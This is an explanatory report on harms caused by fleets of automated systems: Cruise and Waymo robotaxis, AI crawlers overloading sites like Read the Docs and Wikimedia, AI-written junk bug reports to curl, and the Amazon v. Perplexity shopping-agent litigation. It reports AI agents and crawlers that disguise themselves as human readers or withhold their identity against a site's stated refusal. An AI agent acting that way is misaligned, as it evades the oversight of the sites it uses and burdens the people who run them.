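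The cars stopped in North Beach the next evening. On 16 August the City and County of San Francisco (2023) asked the commission to put Cruise's approval on hold, and complained that it set no limit on the size of the fleet. A day later, a Cruise car failed to give way to a fire department vehicle answering an emergency call with its lights and siren on, and the two collided. Months of obstruction reports had not led to a restriction on the fleet, but within days of the crash Cruise agreed with state officials to halve its San Francisco fleet while they investigated, as Fortune (2023) reported.

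### Why the DMV suspended Cruise

On the night of 2 October 2023, a car not operated by Cruise hit a pedestrian on a crossing near Fifth and Market Streets and threw them into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked hard, ran over the pedestrian and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the pedestrian still underneath, travelling about 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour before stopping again. A stopped car should often pull over to clear the lane, but here doing so may have made the pedestrian's injuries worse.

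Cruise met DMV officials the next day and showed them a video that ended at the first stop. According to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the company did not mention that the car had moved again. The DMV learned this from another government agency, asked for the rest of the footage and received it on 13 October.

On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for commercial service and for driverless testing, with immediate effect, but left in place the permit to test with a safety driver on board. The DMV's grounds for ending the commercial service were that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. It based its safety finding about the fleet on what this one car did, which it took to indicate that "Cruise's vehicles may lack the ability" to respond safely when a pedestrian is involved. That inference is reasonable, since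 every car had the same driving policy.

Street obstruction was not among the grounds for suspension in either the order or the California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023), which also covers the testing permit. To resume commercial service, Cruise had to correct the deficiencies that had caused the suspension, which did not include blocking fire engines.

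## 2024–2026: AI crawlers overload websites

In May 2024, one AI company's crawler downloaded 73 terabytes from Read the Docs, a site that hosts the manuals of free software projects. It downloaded almost 10 terabytes in a single day. A bug made the crawler download the same files hundreds of times each, including one that had not changed since 2021. The traffic cost the site more than $5,000. According to Read the Docs' *AI crawlers need to be more respectful* (2024), the company answered the site's emails and paid the bill.

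Crawlers, unlike robotaxi services, need no permit, so website owners who object have had to block them, complain to their operators or sue.

### How a crawler works

A crawler begins with a list of web addresses. It fetches the first page, saves a copy, adds any new links on the page to its list, and moves to the next address. A large operator runs the same program on many machines at once. Search engines have worked this way since the 1990s, and AI companies now use crawlers to collect text and images for training their models. A crawler does not account for the load it puts on a website unless a programmer adds code for that.

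Careful programmers make a crawler pause between requests to the same site and check whether a file has changed before downloading it again. A server can label each version of a file with a short tag, which a returning crawler sends back. If the file has not changed, the server replies with a few hundred bytes instead of the whole file. The crawler at Read the Docs had no bandwidth limit and made no such check. The file from 2021 is 5.9 megabytes, and at that size 73 terabytes is about 12 million downloads, or fewer than five a second over the month. A crawler can therefore run up a large bill without sending requests very fast. Read the Docs now asks automated visitors to keep to one download a second.

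Website owners can also publish a file called robots.txt, which lists the parts of the site that crawlers should leave alone. The instructions can apply to one named crawler or to all of them. Some owners add a crawl delay, the number of seconds a crawler should wait between requests, although this isn't part of the formal standard. A crawler is supposed to read the file first, but if it ignores the instructions, the server still delivers the pages.

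Robots.txt works well when the crawler's operator respects it. In July 2024, Anthropic's crawler sent an unusual amount of traffic to iFixit, a site with free repair guides. iFixit's chief executive, Kyle Wiens, said the site could normally handle crawlers but that "this was an anomaly". The crawling stopped after Wiens added a delay to robots.txt, according to HostingAdvice. This one change was enough because every copy of the crawler followed the same instructions.

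### Why crawlers cost more than readers

Large websites keep copies of their pages in *caches* at data centres around the world. When someone in Brazil opens a Wikipedia article that nobody nearby has read recently, the request goes to a core data centre, and the regional centre stores a copy of the reply. The next reader in the region gets that copy, which is faster and much cheaper. Caching works because people tend to read the same things at the same time.

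Crawlers go through a site in bulk, including pages that hardly anyone opens, so the cache often has no copy and the main servers have to answer the request. Suppose a website receives 10,000 requests in an hour, and its cache can answer 90% of readers' requests but only 65% of crawlers' requests. The main servers would have to answer 1,000 requests if they all came from readers, but 3,500 if they all came from crawlers.

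| | Requests | Answered by the cache | Answered by the main servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers | 6,500 | 5,850 | 650 |
| Crawlers | 3,500 | 2,275 | 1,225 |
| Total | 10,000 | 8,125 | 1,875 |

The crawlers make 35% of all requests but 65% of the resource-intensive ones. They add 54% to the number of requests and nearly triple the main servers' work.

The two cache rates are invented, but the resulting shares match those at the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia. Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto (2025) reported in *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* that bots accounted for about 35% of page views and at least 65% of the most expensive traffic. Any two rates would produce this split if the crawlers' miss rate were about three and a half times the readers' rate.

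Wikimedia staff also found that the bandwidth used to download images, videos and other media had grown by 50% since January 2024. They attributed this largely to programs collecting pictures for AI models from Wikimedia Commons, a library of 144 million files. The extra traffic leaves less room for sudden surges of readers. When former US president Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, his English Wikipedia page had 2.8 million views in a day, which the site could manage. But many people also played a 90-minute video of his 1980 debate with Ronald Reagan. Network traffic doubled, a few of Wikimedia's internet connections filled up for about an hour, and pages loaded slowly for some users until engineers rerouted the traffic. Readers caused this surge, but Wikimedia said it would normally have had the capacity to absorb it.

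Requests from human readers can also miss the cache. Wikimedia Foundation's *Bot traffic at Wikimedia* gives the example of 8 May 2025, when Pope Leo XIV's election was announced. Many people opened his article while editors kept updating it, and each edit made the stored copies out of date. At such moments, readers need the same main servers that the crawlers are using.

Part of the problem at Read the Docs was that the crawler followed an old web address to a download page that the site did not cache, for security reasons. The site planned to fix this, but most of its large files are downloaded so rarely that the cached copies have usually expired by the next request. After Read the Docs blocked all the AI crawlers it could identify, traffic for these files fell from about 800 gigabytes a day to about 200.

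Other sites run short of computing power. Drew DeVault, the founder of SourceHut, which hosts open source code, wrote in March 2025 that the site was having dozens of brief outages a week and that dealing with crawlers took 20% to 100% of his working time each week. The crawlers were requesting the full history of every project, including pages that show who last changed each line of a file, which the server has to compute on request. Techdirt's *AI Crawlers Are Harming Wikimedia, Bringing Open Source Sites To Their Knees* (2025) mentions DeVault among many open source developers with this problem, and notes that lawsuits are not a practical option for them. An administrator of a public archive, quoted in OSnews' *FOSS infrastructure is under attack by AI companies*, paid nothing extra for bandwidth but did not have enough computing power to answer all the searches. Buying more servers seemed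 pointless to the administrator if the crawlers would then send more requests.

In March 2026, Tweed wrote in *New global API rate limits* that automated requests were still putting an unsustainable load on Wikimedia. The foundation was about to limit how fast anyone's programs could request data through its APIs.

### Reports that cost more to read than to write

Volunteers who maintain software have had a similar problem with reports of security flaws. A small team checks every such report for curl, a program that transfers data over the internet and runs in billions of devices. The project began paying rewards for genuine flaws in 2019. Language models then made it easy to write a long, plausible report about a flaw that didn't exist.

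Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, wrote in July 2025 that about a fifth of that year's reports were worthless AI output and that only about 5% of all reports described real vulnerabilities. Each report occupied three or four people for half an hour or more, though the sender of a false report might have spent a minute on it. At three people and half an hour each, the team would spend 30 hours on reports for every real vulnerability.

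The project first asked people to disclose whether they had used AI, and banned those who sent junk. At the end of January 2026 it stopped paying rewards, to remove the incentive to send unchecked reports. This also took money away from honest researchers. AI tools had proved useful when someone competent chose them and reviewed the results. A few months earlier, a researcher using them this way had sent Stenberg a list of problems that led to dozens of fixes.

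These reports came from many people using various models, so curl's maintainers had no single operator to complain to. Crawlers do have operators, but a website owner often can't find out who they are.

### Finding the operator from server logs

For each request, a web server's log usually records the time, the sender's network address, the page, and the *user agent*, a short text in which the program identifies itself. Some crawlers include their operator's name and a contact address there, which is how Read the Docs knew whom to email about the 73 terabytes.

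Websites can't always trace a crawler that identifies itself. In June 2024, someone used one of Facebook's downloading tools to take 10 terabytes from Read the Docs. The site wrote to the address in the user agent, but the email bounced, and Facebook never replied to the site's messages. Read the Docs thought an outsider was probably using the tool, but it could also have been Meta, Facebook's parent company, collecting data for an AI project.

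If a crawler doesn't identify itself, an administrator has to look at its behaviour. It may request thousands of unpopular pages in order, or never run JavaScript code, which browsers run automatically. Wikimedia noticed the second sign while moving between systems, when only a fraction of the resource-intensive traffic behaved like browsers. Administrators of smaller sites often don't look until something breaks. *Are AI Bots Knocking Cultural Heritage Offline* (Weinberg, 2025) found that most museums, libraries and archives with online collections did not recognise bot traffic until it affected their sites.

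Some crawlers now imitate human readers. Wikipedia seemed to have many more visitors than usual in May and June 2025, a large share of them from Brazil. After Wikimedia updated its detection system and rechecked the figures, it attributed much of the increase to bots designed to look like people, according to heise online's *Wikipedia: Bot traffic increasingly disguises itself as human*. A small site has little chance of detecting such bots if Wikimedia can miss them for months. A research lab at Pratt Institute found that disguised bots were making nearly a million requests a day, about 12 every second.

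An administrator who is sure that a visitor is a program may still not know who runs it. The sender can write anything in the user agent, and the network address may belong to a hosting company or a private home. DeVault described requests from tens of thousands of addresses, mostly home connections, none of which sent more than one request in any period SourceHut measured. Plonka could confirm the source of the 2003 router flood by downloading Netgear's firmware, but a crawler's program stays on its operator's machines, where outsiders can't inspect it.

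Knowing who runs a crawler helps to get faults fixed as well as to assign blame. The faulty crawler at Read the Docs downloaded one file hundreds of times, which wasted both the site's money and the crawler company's. Both had reason to want the bug fixed, but the company learned of it from Read the Docs. If the crawler had hidden its identity, the site could have blocked it but not reported the bug, and the same fault would have continued at other sites.

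### What the remedies cost everyone else

The usual defence is a *rate limit*, a maximum number of requests that the server accepts from one address in a given time. It stops a single fast crawler but not a large fleet. With a limit of four requests a second for each address, 10,000 addresses could still send 40,000 a second. Lowering the limit eventually affects readers, especially in universities and offices where many people share one address. Read the Docs found its limits ineffective because the requests came from so many addresses. It also couldn't limit requests by user agent, the text that identifies a browser, because many readers use the same one.

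Limits also restrict welcome uses. In April 2025, Wikimedia's rules limited bots to downloading media at 25 megabits a second. At that speed, a bot can collect about 270 gigabytes a day, or just under 100 terabytes a year. This is ample for most research but very slow for copying all of Wikimedia Commons, which its free licences allow.

Read the Docs blocked every crawler classified as an AI crawler by Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites. This worked, but it also blocked any AI crawlers that had behaved well. A crawler that gives its real name is the easiest to block, so operators have a reason to stop giving it.

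*Proof-of-work* checks require a browser to solve a puzzle before it can load a page, so the site doesn't need to identify the visitor. The puzzle takes many attempts to solve but only one to verify. Anubis, a free program that spread quickly among open source sites in 2025, sends the browser a text. The browser must find a number that, when combined with the text and scrambled in a fixed way, gives an output starting with a certain number of zeros. Each output digit has 16 possible values, so four zeros take 16⁴ = 65,536 attempts on average. A laptop can do this almost at once, but an old phone may need several seconds. The standard check blocks anyone who has switched off JavaScript, and it may also block search engines and archives unless the site's administrator makes exceptions.

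A determined operator can solve the puzzles for little money. A processor that makes a million attempts a second can solve a million of them in about 18 hours, and renting one for that long costs very little. The check works mainly against crawlers that don't run JavaScript or whose operators haven't adapted them. Making the puzzles hard enough to deter a rich company would make the site unusable on cheap phones. Still, the archive administrator in OSnews's account was considering Anubis because it seemed "less draconian" than the alternatives, which included blocking whole ranges of addresses.

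*Signed identities* address the attribution problem. The operator creates a pair of mathematically linked keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other on its website. Its crawler signs each request with the secret key, and the site it visits checks the signature with the published key. Nobody else can produce a valid signature, so the site knows who is responsible. Cloudflare and other companies have been developing a common format, Web Bot Auth, through the internet's main standards body.

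A signature proves who sent a request but doesn't show whether the crawler behaves well. Sites also can't assume that an unsigned request comes from a crawler, because ordinary readers won't have signatures either. Operators will only want to sign if sites treat signed crawlers better, and then whoever decides which signatures to trust gains a good deal of power over the web.

*Payment per crawl* could build on this. In July 2025, Cloudflare began a trial in which a site can respond to a crawler with a price instead of a page. The crawler can agree to pay and request the page again, or leave. A price that only covered bandwidth could be tiny. Read the Docs paid about seven cents a gigabyte in May 2024, so a 5.9-megabyte file cost it about 0.04 cents. A crawler that downloaded the file 500 times would owe about 20 cents, but one that downloaded 73 terabytes would owe the full $5,000. The bug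 would then show up on the operator's own bill, perhaps before anyone had to email the operator about it.

But sites can charge much more than their costs, and a price that is trivial for Google could exclude a student or a charity. Wikimedia has made paid-access agreements with Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and others. *Mining the commons* accepts that these agreements can be read as simple cost recovery, but compares them to enclosure, the fencing-off of common land for private gain. Since so many bots are collecting the same material for the same purpose, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, suggests using dedicated data providers instead, so that one shared copy could serve many companies.

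### The case for open access

Crawler operators can reasonably argue that website owners publish pages for others to read, and that search engines and web archives could not exist if they needed permission from every site. Barriers to crawling also favour companies that already have large collections or the money to negotiate, and a new search engine or a university group has neither.

Crawler operators can also argue that some sites leave them no better method. In the comments on the article by Mueller and colleagues, the Wikipedia editor HaeB pointed out that Wikimedia offers Wikipedia's text as bulk downloads, which put much less strain on its servers, but had offered no such download of Commons media for over a decade. Anyone who wanted the pictures had to fetch them one at a time. HaeB feared that restricting this access without offering an alternative would also end the right to copy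 the whole project and start a rival, which protects volunteers if the foundation ever goes wrong.

Mueller agreed that bulk files could help researchers and developers but doubted that they would satisfy the companies. Crawlers were also collecting text from Wikimedia that it already offered in bulk, probably because companies prefer one tool that works on every site. This fits the experience of Read the Docs, which offered to build a system that would tell AI companies which files had changed, so that they could download only those. No company had contacted it except in response to complaints about abuse.

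The argument for open access is strongest for letting crawlers read a site, but it doesn't justify downloading an unchanged file hundreds of times when the crawler's operator gains nothing from the repeat downloads.

### The legal force of robots.txt

The formal standard for robots.txt, published in 2022, states that its rules are not a form of access authorisation. Courts have given the file little legal force by itself. In December 2025, a federal judge in New York dismissed a claim by the publisher Ziff Davis that OpenAI had illegally circumvented a technical protection by ignoring robots.txt. The judge compared the file to a keep-off-the-grass sign, which doesn't control access to a lawn. A site owner can still use the file as evidence that a company knew its crawler was unwelcome.

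If crawlers harm a website's servers, the owner may have a claim for *trespass to chattels*, an old legal action against people who interfere with someone else's movable property. In 2000, the auction site eBay used it to obtain a court order against Bidder's Edge, a company that compared auctions across sites. Its crawler made about 100,000 requests a day to eBay, which was at most about 1.5% of eBay's traffic. The judge was concerned that if other companies did the same, their crawlers could together seriously impair the site.

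Three years later, California's supreme court made such claims harder. A former Intel employee had sent emails criticizing the company to thousands of its staff, and the court held in *Intel v. Hamidi* that this was not trespass because it had neither damaged Intel's computers nor impaired their functioning. A site owner could meet this test if a crawler knocked the site offline, but would find it much harder if thirty companies each added 3% to the load, since no single crawler would do noticeable damage. In either case, the owner also has to know whom to sue.

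The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, is even less suited to this problem. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, found that collecting data from public web pages probably does not violate the act. The separate question of password-protected pages reached the same court in 2026.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

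The AI company Perplexity released the web browser Comet in 2025. Its optional assistant is a language-model agent that can shop on Amazon for the user. The assistant takes screenshots of the page on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for the next step. Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive before the launch that it would not allow this. Identifying the assistant in the browser's user-agent string would have let Amazon block it, but Perplexity chose not to do so.

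Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the federal hacking law and its Californian equivalent. In March 2026 a district judge ordered Perplexity to keep its assistant off Amazon while the case continued, although she had indicated it was a close call. The appeals court suspended the order while it considered Perplexity's appeal.

Perplexity argued that its agent acts for the user. It said its own computers never contacted Amazon's, because Amazon sent its pages to the customer's computer, as it would for any browser. It compared the agent to Apple's Safari, which can fill in a customer's address and card details at the checkout without anyone thinking that Apple has entered Amazon's systems. Amazon replied that Safari doesn't decide where to click, whereas Perplexity's servers were directing the agent, so the company was responsible for what it did. According to MediaPost's *Perplexity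 Presses Appeals Court To Scrap Amazon Ban*, Amazon compared Perplexity to someone who posts a bomb and blames the postman. Perplexity objected that its users were not mere deliverymen carrying out its instructions.

On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit sided with Perplexity and cancelled the order. Judge Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, wrote that the law applies to the person or company that accesses a computer, and that the user accessed Amazon with the help of the assistant, which is "a tool, not a person". The judges also noted that because this is mainly a criminal law, courts should resolve any ambiguity against liability. Amazon's reading might have exposed ordinary customers to prosecution for helping Perplexity.

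Amazon's evidence of harm didn't persuade the court either. Amazon had argued that the assistant might not find customers the best price or delivery option, which the court considered too abstract. Only one of the security risks its expert described involved a shopping website, and that website wasn't Amazon. Amazon also complained that AI traffic forced it to filter out false ad views before it could charge advertisers, according to EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites*. This is closer to the costs Wikimedia and Read the Docs have measured.

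The court kept its ruling narrow. It left open whether Perplexity could be liable under other laws, including trespass, and whether a company that controlled its agent more closely would itself be accessing the site. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) concludes that an agent's technical design may therefore matter a great deal. For instance, a company that runs the browser on its own servers could not say that only the user's computer had contacted Amazon.

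Suppose courts extended this reasoning to a fault shared by every copy of the assistant, such as an update that makes it reload every page a hundred times. Each user would have accessed the site, but none would have written the faulty policy or be able to correct it. The site could ban its own customers, but Perplexity, the only party able to repair every copy, would not be liable under the hacking law. To hold Perplexity liable, the site would need one of the other claims that the court left open.

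The lawyer Kieran McCarthy had called the district court's decision "a shockingly poor effort" and welcomed the reversal, but he warned in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) that Perplexity might not be safe yet. In comments on the same post, the law professor Eric Goldman was less sure what a good rule would be. He argued that if sites can make any visit unlawful through their terms, people will break rules they have never read. But he also thought that Amazon had made its wishes clear, and that server owners need some power to turn away hostile traffic, even though they will claim more power than they should have.

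Amazon asked the court to reconsider and lost again on 10 September, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported. In its ruling, the court had said that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. Amazon took up that suggestion on 21 September by filing a new version of its complaint that relies on contract law, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). Amazon also accused Perplexity of making a claim to the appeals court that its own servers contradicted.

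The evening before, Amazon had begun blocking Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from the sites where Muse can shop. Meta's users now see a message saying that an unauthorised agent violates conditions that Amazon's customers have agreed to. Amazon says that Muse does not identify itself while browsing, but Amazon detected it anyway.

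## 2024–2026: robotaxis disturb residential streets

On 28 July 2024, Waymo's driverless cars began honking at one another in a San Francisco parking lot next to apartment buildings, where they parked and recharged between rides. The horns woke a resident, Sophia Tung, at about 5 am, according to NewsNation's *Driverless Waymo cars still honking despite software fix*.

Waymo cars honk as a safety feature when another vehicle reverses towards them, according to heise online's *Honking in parking lots at night*. This is useful on a street, where a human driver may be backing up without looking. In the parking lot, the reversing vehicle was another Waymo car, which had its own sensors and no driver to warn, and most of the people who heard the horns were neighbours in bed.

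Crowding made the problem much worse. Suppose each car in a lot reverses four times a night, and each time has a one in ten chance of coming close to any particular other car. Ten cars would cause about 36 honks a night, and forty would cause about 624, or about 17 times as many. A test with a few cars could easily miss this. Waymo said in a statement to The Independent that the feature had worked well in the city, but that the company had not expected so much honking "in our own parking lots".

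Tung pointed two cameras at the lot and streamed the video online 24 hours a day. After Waymo changed the software, the stream showed scores of cars manoeuvring around each other one morning without mass honking. But Engadget's *Waymo director says the company's cars won't honk at each other anymore* reported that the stream showed them honking again at 4 am on Saturday 17 August. Two days later a Waymo director named Nihalani joined the livestream and said that the cars were never meant to honk at each other in a parking lot, and that the whole fleet now had an update to stop it. Pena's *Waymo exec. joins livestream, apologizes to SF residents for robotaxi honking mess* (2024) reported that the company also apologised and offered the neighbours ice cream.

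The honking had gone on for about three weeks. Tung's stream gave the neighbours a continuous record, much as the fire department's log had for firefighters, and let anyone check whether a fix had worked.

### Empty cars in an Atlanta cul-de-sac

A robotaxi without a passenger can keep driving, park on the street or go to a depot, and residents have complained about all three.

In the spring of 2026, empty Waymo cars began circling in and out of Battleview Drive, a dead-end street in northwest Atlanta. A resident told the local station WSB-TV that about 50 had come through between 6 and 7 the previous morning. This was an estimate, and the resident may have counted some cars more than once. The station's reporter saw only one Waymo car there around mid-morning, with someone in the driver's seat. But the neighbours had videos, and Waymo did not deny the problem.

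One resident put a children's safety sign in the road. It kept the cars out of the cul-de-sac, but at one point eight of them got stuck trying to turn round. They all ran the same policy, so the sign probably caused each of them the same difficulty.

The residents said they had contacted Waymo and got no reply, so they also contacted their city council member and the state transport department. Waymo then told WSB-TV that it had "already addressed this routing behavior". The Atlanta Journal-Constitution covered the story on 15 May in *Empty Waymos invade Atlanta neighborhood, keep circling cul-de-sac* (2026).

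Waymo did not explain why its cars had gone to Battleview Drive or what it had changed. One neighbour said the cars were visiting almost every small cul-de-sac in the area, so if Waymo only removed Battleview Drive from their routes, the problem could continue on other streets. Waymo's test cars had already spent weeks turning round in a San Francisco dead end in 2021.

### Waiting at the kerb in Los Angeles

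Robotaxis that park between rides instead of circling still take up space. In May 2026, Waymo cars began stopping outside Chuck Hudson's home in Westchester, a Los Angeles neighbourhood near the airport. Hudson told ABC7 Los Angeles (*LA neighborhood swamped with parked Waymos causing frustration among residents*, 2026) that they came between six and twelve times a day, sometimes at 1 or 2 am, and that their headlights shone through the windows and their reversing alerts were audible in the bedroom. His security camera recorded several of them trying to park at the same stretch of kerb.

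Parking was already scarce because travellers leave their cars there to avoid paying for airport parking. Another resident, Stephanie Herrera, didn't mind the Waymo cars and said they were usually "in and out".

Waymo said that parking between trips reduces congestion, saves energy and gets cars to riders faster. These are good reasons to park the cars rather than have them circle the block. But parking helps Waymo, its riders and the city's traffic in general, while it disturbs the people who live on whichever street the software selects. Traci Park, the local council member, said the practice also broke city law.

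After Hudson complained to Waymo and to Park, Waymo stopped using that block, but its cars kept parking on nearby streets. Park said Waymo had agreed that its cars would stop waiting anywhere in Westchester. The cars will still need to wait somewhere between rides, so they may disturb another neighbourhood unless Waymo finds a place where they bother nobody.

### Do fines change a fleet's behaviour?

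Parking tickets are a better record than complaints because each ticket lists a date, a place and an offence. A city can also ticket a vehicle without identifying a driver.

Waymo's cars in Austin, Texas, had received 83 tickets worth $9,325 by July 2026. Carscoops' *64 Of Waymo's 83 Austin Tickets Came From One Parking Habit*, which relays city records obtained by The Wall Street Journal, reports that 64 were for parking in tow-away zones, 13 for unpaid meters and nine for double parking. (These add up to 86, so some tickets may fall into two categories.) So many tickets for the same violation suggest a shared fault but don't prove one, because a ticket doesn't record whether the car was waiting for its next job or picking someone up. Illegal parking in those two situations could have different causes in the software.

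San Francisco has issued about a hundred times as many tickets. *Waymo Slapped With About 8,300 Traffic tickets in 18 Months* (Herger, 2026) gives the city's figures, which are the basis for the daily rates below.

| Period | Parking tickets | Tickets per day |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 589 | 1.6 |
| 2025 | 4,178 | 11.4 |
| 1 January to 17 July 2026 | 4,131 | 20.9 |

The 8,309 tickets since January 2025 cost Waymo $957,008. The fleet grew over this period, and the city may have enforced the rules more strictly, so the increase does not show that each car parks worse than before. The city would need the number of tickets per stop to determine that. The difference between the two cities is also hard to interpret because it partly reflects how often parking officers check for violations.

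Still, there is little sign that the fines have solved the problem. They average about $115 and, at the 2026 rate, cost Waymo about $2,400 a day, or $2 for each of the 1,200 or more cars it operates in the San Francisco Bay Area. If one illegal stop in 50 leads to a ticket, the expected fine is $2.30 per stop, which Waymo might reasonably pay to spare a passenger a walk.

Waymo's cars received 577 tickets at 85 North Point Street, near Fisherman's Wharf, and another 369 outside a parking garage two blocks away, together 11% of the total. Waymo receives all its cars' tickets, so it could tell every car to avoid an address where they keep getting them. Unless most of those tickets came in a short burst, Waymo either didn't use the information or decided that stopping there was worth the fines.

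Herger blames the city more than the company. The cars stop where passengers have ordered them, and a legal space is often too far away. San Francisco has nearly 500,000 registered vehicles, and Herger would prefer the city to give shared cars some of the kerb now used by private ones. This is a fair defence of double parking on a crowded street, but a weaker one of stopping in transit zones, the most common offence, with 2,038 tickets. Bus passengers who can't board at the kerb because a robotaxi is in the way get nothing from the fine. A penalty that rose with each repeat offence at the same address would give Waymo a stronger reason to change its map.

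### Charging lots beside bedrooms in Santa Monica

In November 2024, Waymo began using two charging lots at 1222 and 1310 Broadway in Santa Monica, on the western edge of Los Angeles. The charging company Voltera runs the lots on rented land, and they serve cars from across the Los Angeles area. Apartment buildings are nearby. Ferris (2026), in *Lawsuits fly in dispute over Waymo's Santa Monica charging station*, called the resulting conflict the first serious dispute over robotaxi charging.

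Neighbours first complained about the reversing beep. By May 2025 a petition against it had 85 signatures, and Waymo said in response that the noise met local standards, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Change.org petition calls on Waymo to cut down noise* (2025). The beep protects bystanders, because electric cars are quiet. US rules require them to make a sound at low speeds so that pedestrians, especially blind people, can hear them coming.

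Waymo therefore consulted federal regulators before changing anything. That summer it made the beep quieter for cars driving themselves inside the lots, but not on public streets (Hall 2025, *Waymo reduces noise inside local storage depots*). Waymo later said this had cut the noise by more than 90%. If it meant sound power, a 90% cut is 10 decibels, which most people hear as roughly half as loud.

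In September the city told Waymo that noise complaints had subsided, according to Waymo's later lawsuit. But in a letter of 19 November, the city counted more than 40 complaints since January, over half of them since August, from at least 15 residents. The Santa Monica Daily Press article *Waymo hits deadline for ending overnight operations in Santa Monica* quotes neighbours who had heard "12, 24, 40, or even 85 consecutive beeps" at night. They also described flashing lights, humming and loud conversations among staff. Late at night on 2 November, dozens of cars filled an alley beside the lots, and attendants needed about 20 minutes to clear them.

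The city council voted 6–0 on 18 November to demand that the lots close between 11 pm and 6 am. The letter sent the next day gave the companies a week to comply, but Waymo refused.

### Which noise came from the driving policy

The residents heard all this as one disturbance, but it had several causes, and a software update could remove only some of them.

| Disturbance | Main cause | What Waymo did |
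|---|---|---|
| Reversing beeps | The cars' warning sound, and a policy that makes them reverse often | Made the beep quieter inside the lots |
| Traffic and queues in the alley | Routing, and sometimes residents who blocked the cars | Adjusted routes, limited how many cars move at once, and updated the software on 15 December 2025 |
| Flashing lights | The cars' software | Designed the same update to turn off some lights during charging |
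| Humming and clicking | Cars and chargers on the site | Halved the time cars spend there and used less charging capacity than its permits allow |
| Vacuuming and conversation | Staff | Banned vacuuming from 9 pm to 7 am |

The number of copies matters even for noises that no driving policy controls. If one car produces a sound level of *L*₁ decibels at a window, *n* identical cars at the same distance produce

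$$L_n = L_1 + 10\log_{10} n$$

Residents reported as many as 58 cars at one site. Together, 58 cars would be about 18 decibels louder than one, or a little more than three times as loud to most listeners. The cars stand at different distances, so the increase over the nearest car is smaller.

Of the things that disturbed residents, the routing most clearly resulted from the cars' shared driving policy. A human taxi driver returning to a depot might take any of several streets, but the Waymo cars kept using the same alley. The Samohi, the newspaper of Santa Monica High School, cites residents' reports of more than 300 cars a day, or about one every five minutes. Romy Ganschow, the city's lawyer, told the paper that the city had wanted the cars to spread out instead of going past the same people's windows "over and over and over again".

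Waymo said in a statement to ABC7 Los Angeles (*City of Santa Monica asking judge to declare 2 Waymo recharging stations*, 2026) that the city's transportation department had asked it to use the alley. The Samohi also reports that the city made this request, to reduce traffic on the streets, and reversed it after residents complained. The city was therefore partly responsible for the mistake that the cars repeated every few minutes.

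Some residents deliberately added to the queues. In early 2025, one known as Stacker One began standing in front of the cars or walking very slowly ahead of them, hoping to make Waymo shut the lots. Neighbours called this "stacking the Waymos". It works because every car is designed to stop for people, so one pedestrian in an alley can hold up a whole line. Other residents used traffic cones. Hernandez reports in *Fight between Waymo and Santa Monica goes to court* that Waymo tried and failed to get a temporary restraining order against one resident.

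Blocked cars may also have to reverse, and in the alley they did so at full volume. Waymo could therefore argue that its opponents had caused some of the noise they complained about. But Waymo estimated that one resident caused only about 15% of the reported congestion incidents, which leaves about 85% with some other cause.

### Two lawsuits in eight days

On 10 December 2025 the city offered the companies a list of ten demands as an alternative to closing the lots at night. Most concerned the cars' behaviour. The cars were not to queue in the alleys, and had to enter one at a time, turn off all outside lights while charging and stay out of the surrounding half-mile at night except under set conditions. Ganschow said the companies rejected wider circulation as too burdensome. Waymo said the city would accept none of its offers and had not approved its proposed walls, awnings and extra entrance.

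Waymo sued first, on 17 December. The Santa Monica Daily Press article *Waymo beats Santa Monica to the courthouse with surprise lawsuit* sets out the company's case. Waymo argued that the city had approved the lots for a fleet of autonomous vehicles in October 2023, explicitly allowing use 24 hours a day, and that state law limits how much a city can obstruct electric car charging. It said the city had never formally cited it for a violation or produced evidence that the noise exceeded any standard. It also said the lots kept cars available across its Los Angeles service area, including for more than 50,000 rides that began or ended in Santa Monica that November.

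The city sued a week later. Fox 11 Los Angeles' *Santa Monica calls Waymo charging sites a 'public nuisance'* reported that it asked a court to declare the lots a public nuisance and either close them at night or order other measures. On the permits, the city replied that the state law governs how companies get permission to install chargers and doesn't allow them to disturb the neighbours afterwards.

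Santa Monica would have had an easier case if it had limited fleet facilities' hours before any operator moved in. In August 2026, staff in neighbouring Culver City asked their council for a 45-day moratorium on new fleet facilities to give them time to write such rules. The council did not have the votes to pass it, according to Culver City Crossroads' *City Council Refuses Moratorium on AV Fleet Facilities* (2026).

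### The test for public nuisance

Under California's Civil Code, a nuisance includes anything that harms health, offends the senses or obstructs the use of property, if it interferes with people's comfortable enjoyment of life or property. The nuisance is public if it affects a whole neighbourhood or a considerable number of people at the same time, even if some suffer more than others. The state supreme court added in *People ex rel. Gallo v. Acuna* (1997) that the interference must be substantial and unreasonable.

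An interference is substantial if it would seriously bother a normal person. One very light sleeper's complaint would not be enough to show that, so the city collected sworn statements from 12 residents. Paula Achter, who is 69 and works from home, had moved her desk and changed her sleeping habits. Victoria Benchuk said the noise woke her five-year-old son, who is autistic, two to four nights a week, which had not happened before the lot opened.

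A court decides whether the interference is unreasonable by weighing the harm against the activity's social value. Waymo had a serious argument, since tens of thousands of people use its cars in Santa Monica each month and some have few other ways to get home at night. The city did not dispute that the service was useful, but argued that the service could continue while the lots closed for seven hours.

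The nuisance test suits harm from a fleet unusually well because it considers the total effect. One car that beeps twice in an alley at 3 am breaks no rule and bothers people only briefly, but a nuisance claim can cover all 300 cars together. The city also doesn't have to prove which part of the noise came from the driving policy, the chargers or the staff, since Waymo's operation of the lots caused all of it.

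Nuisance law is less useful against a problem that moves, because by the time a court heard a case about Battleview Drive, the cars would probably be circling somewhere else.

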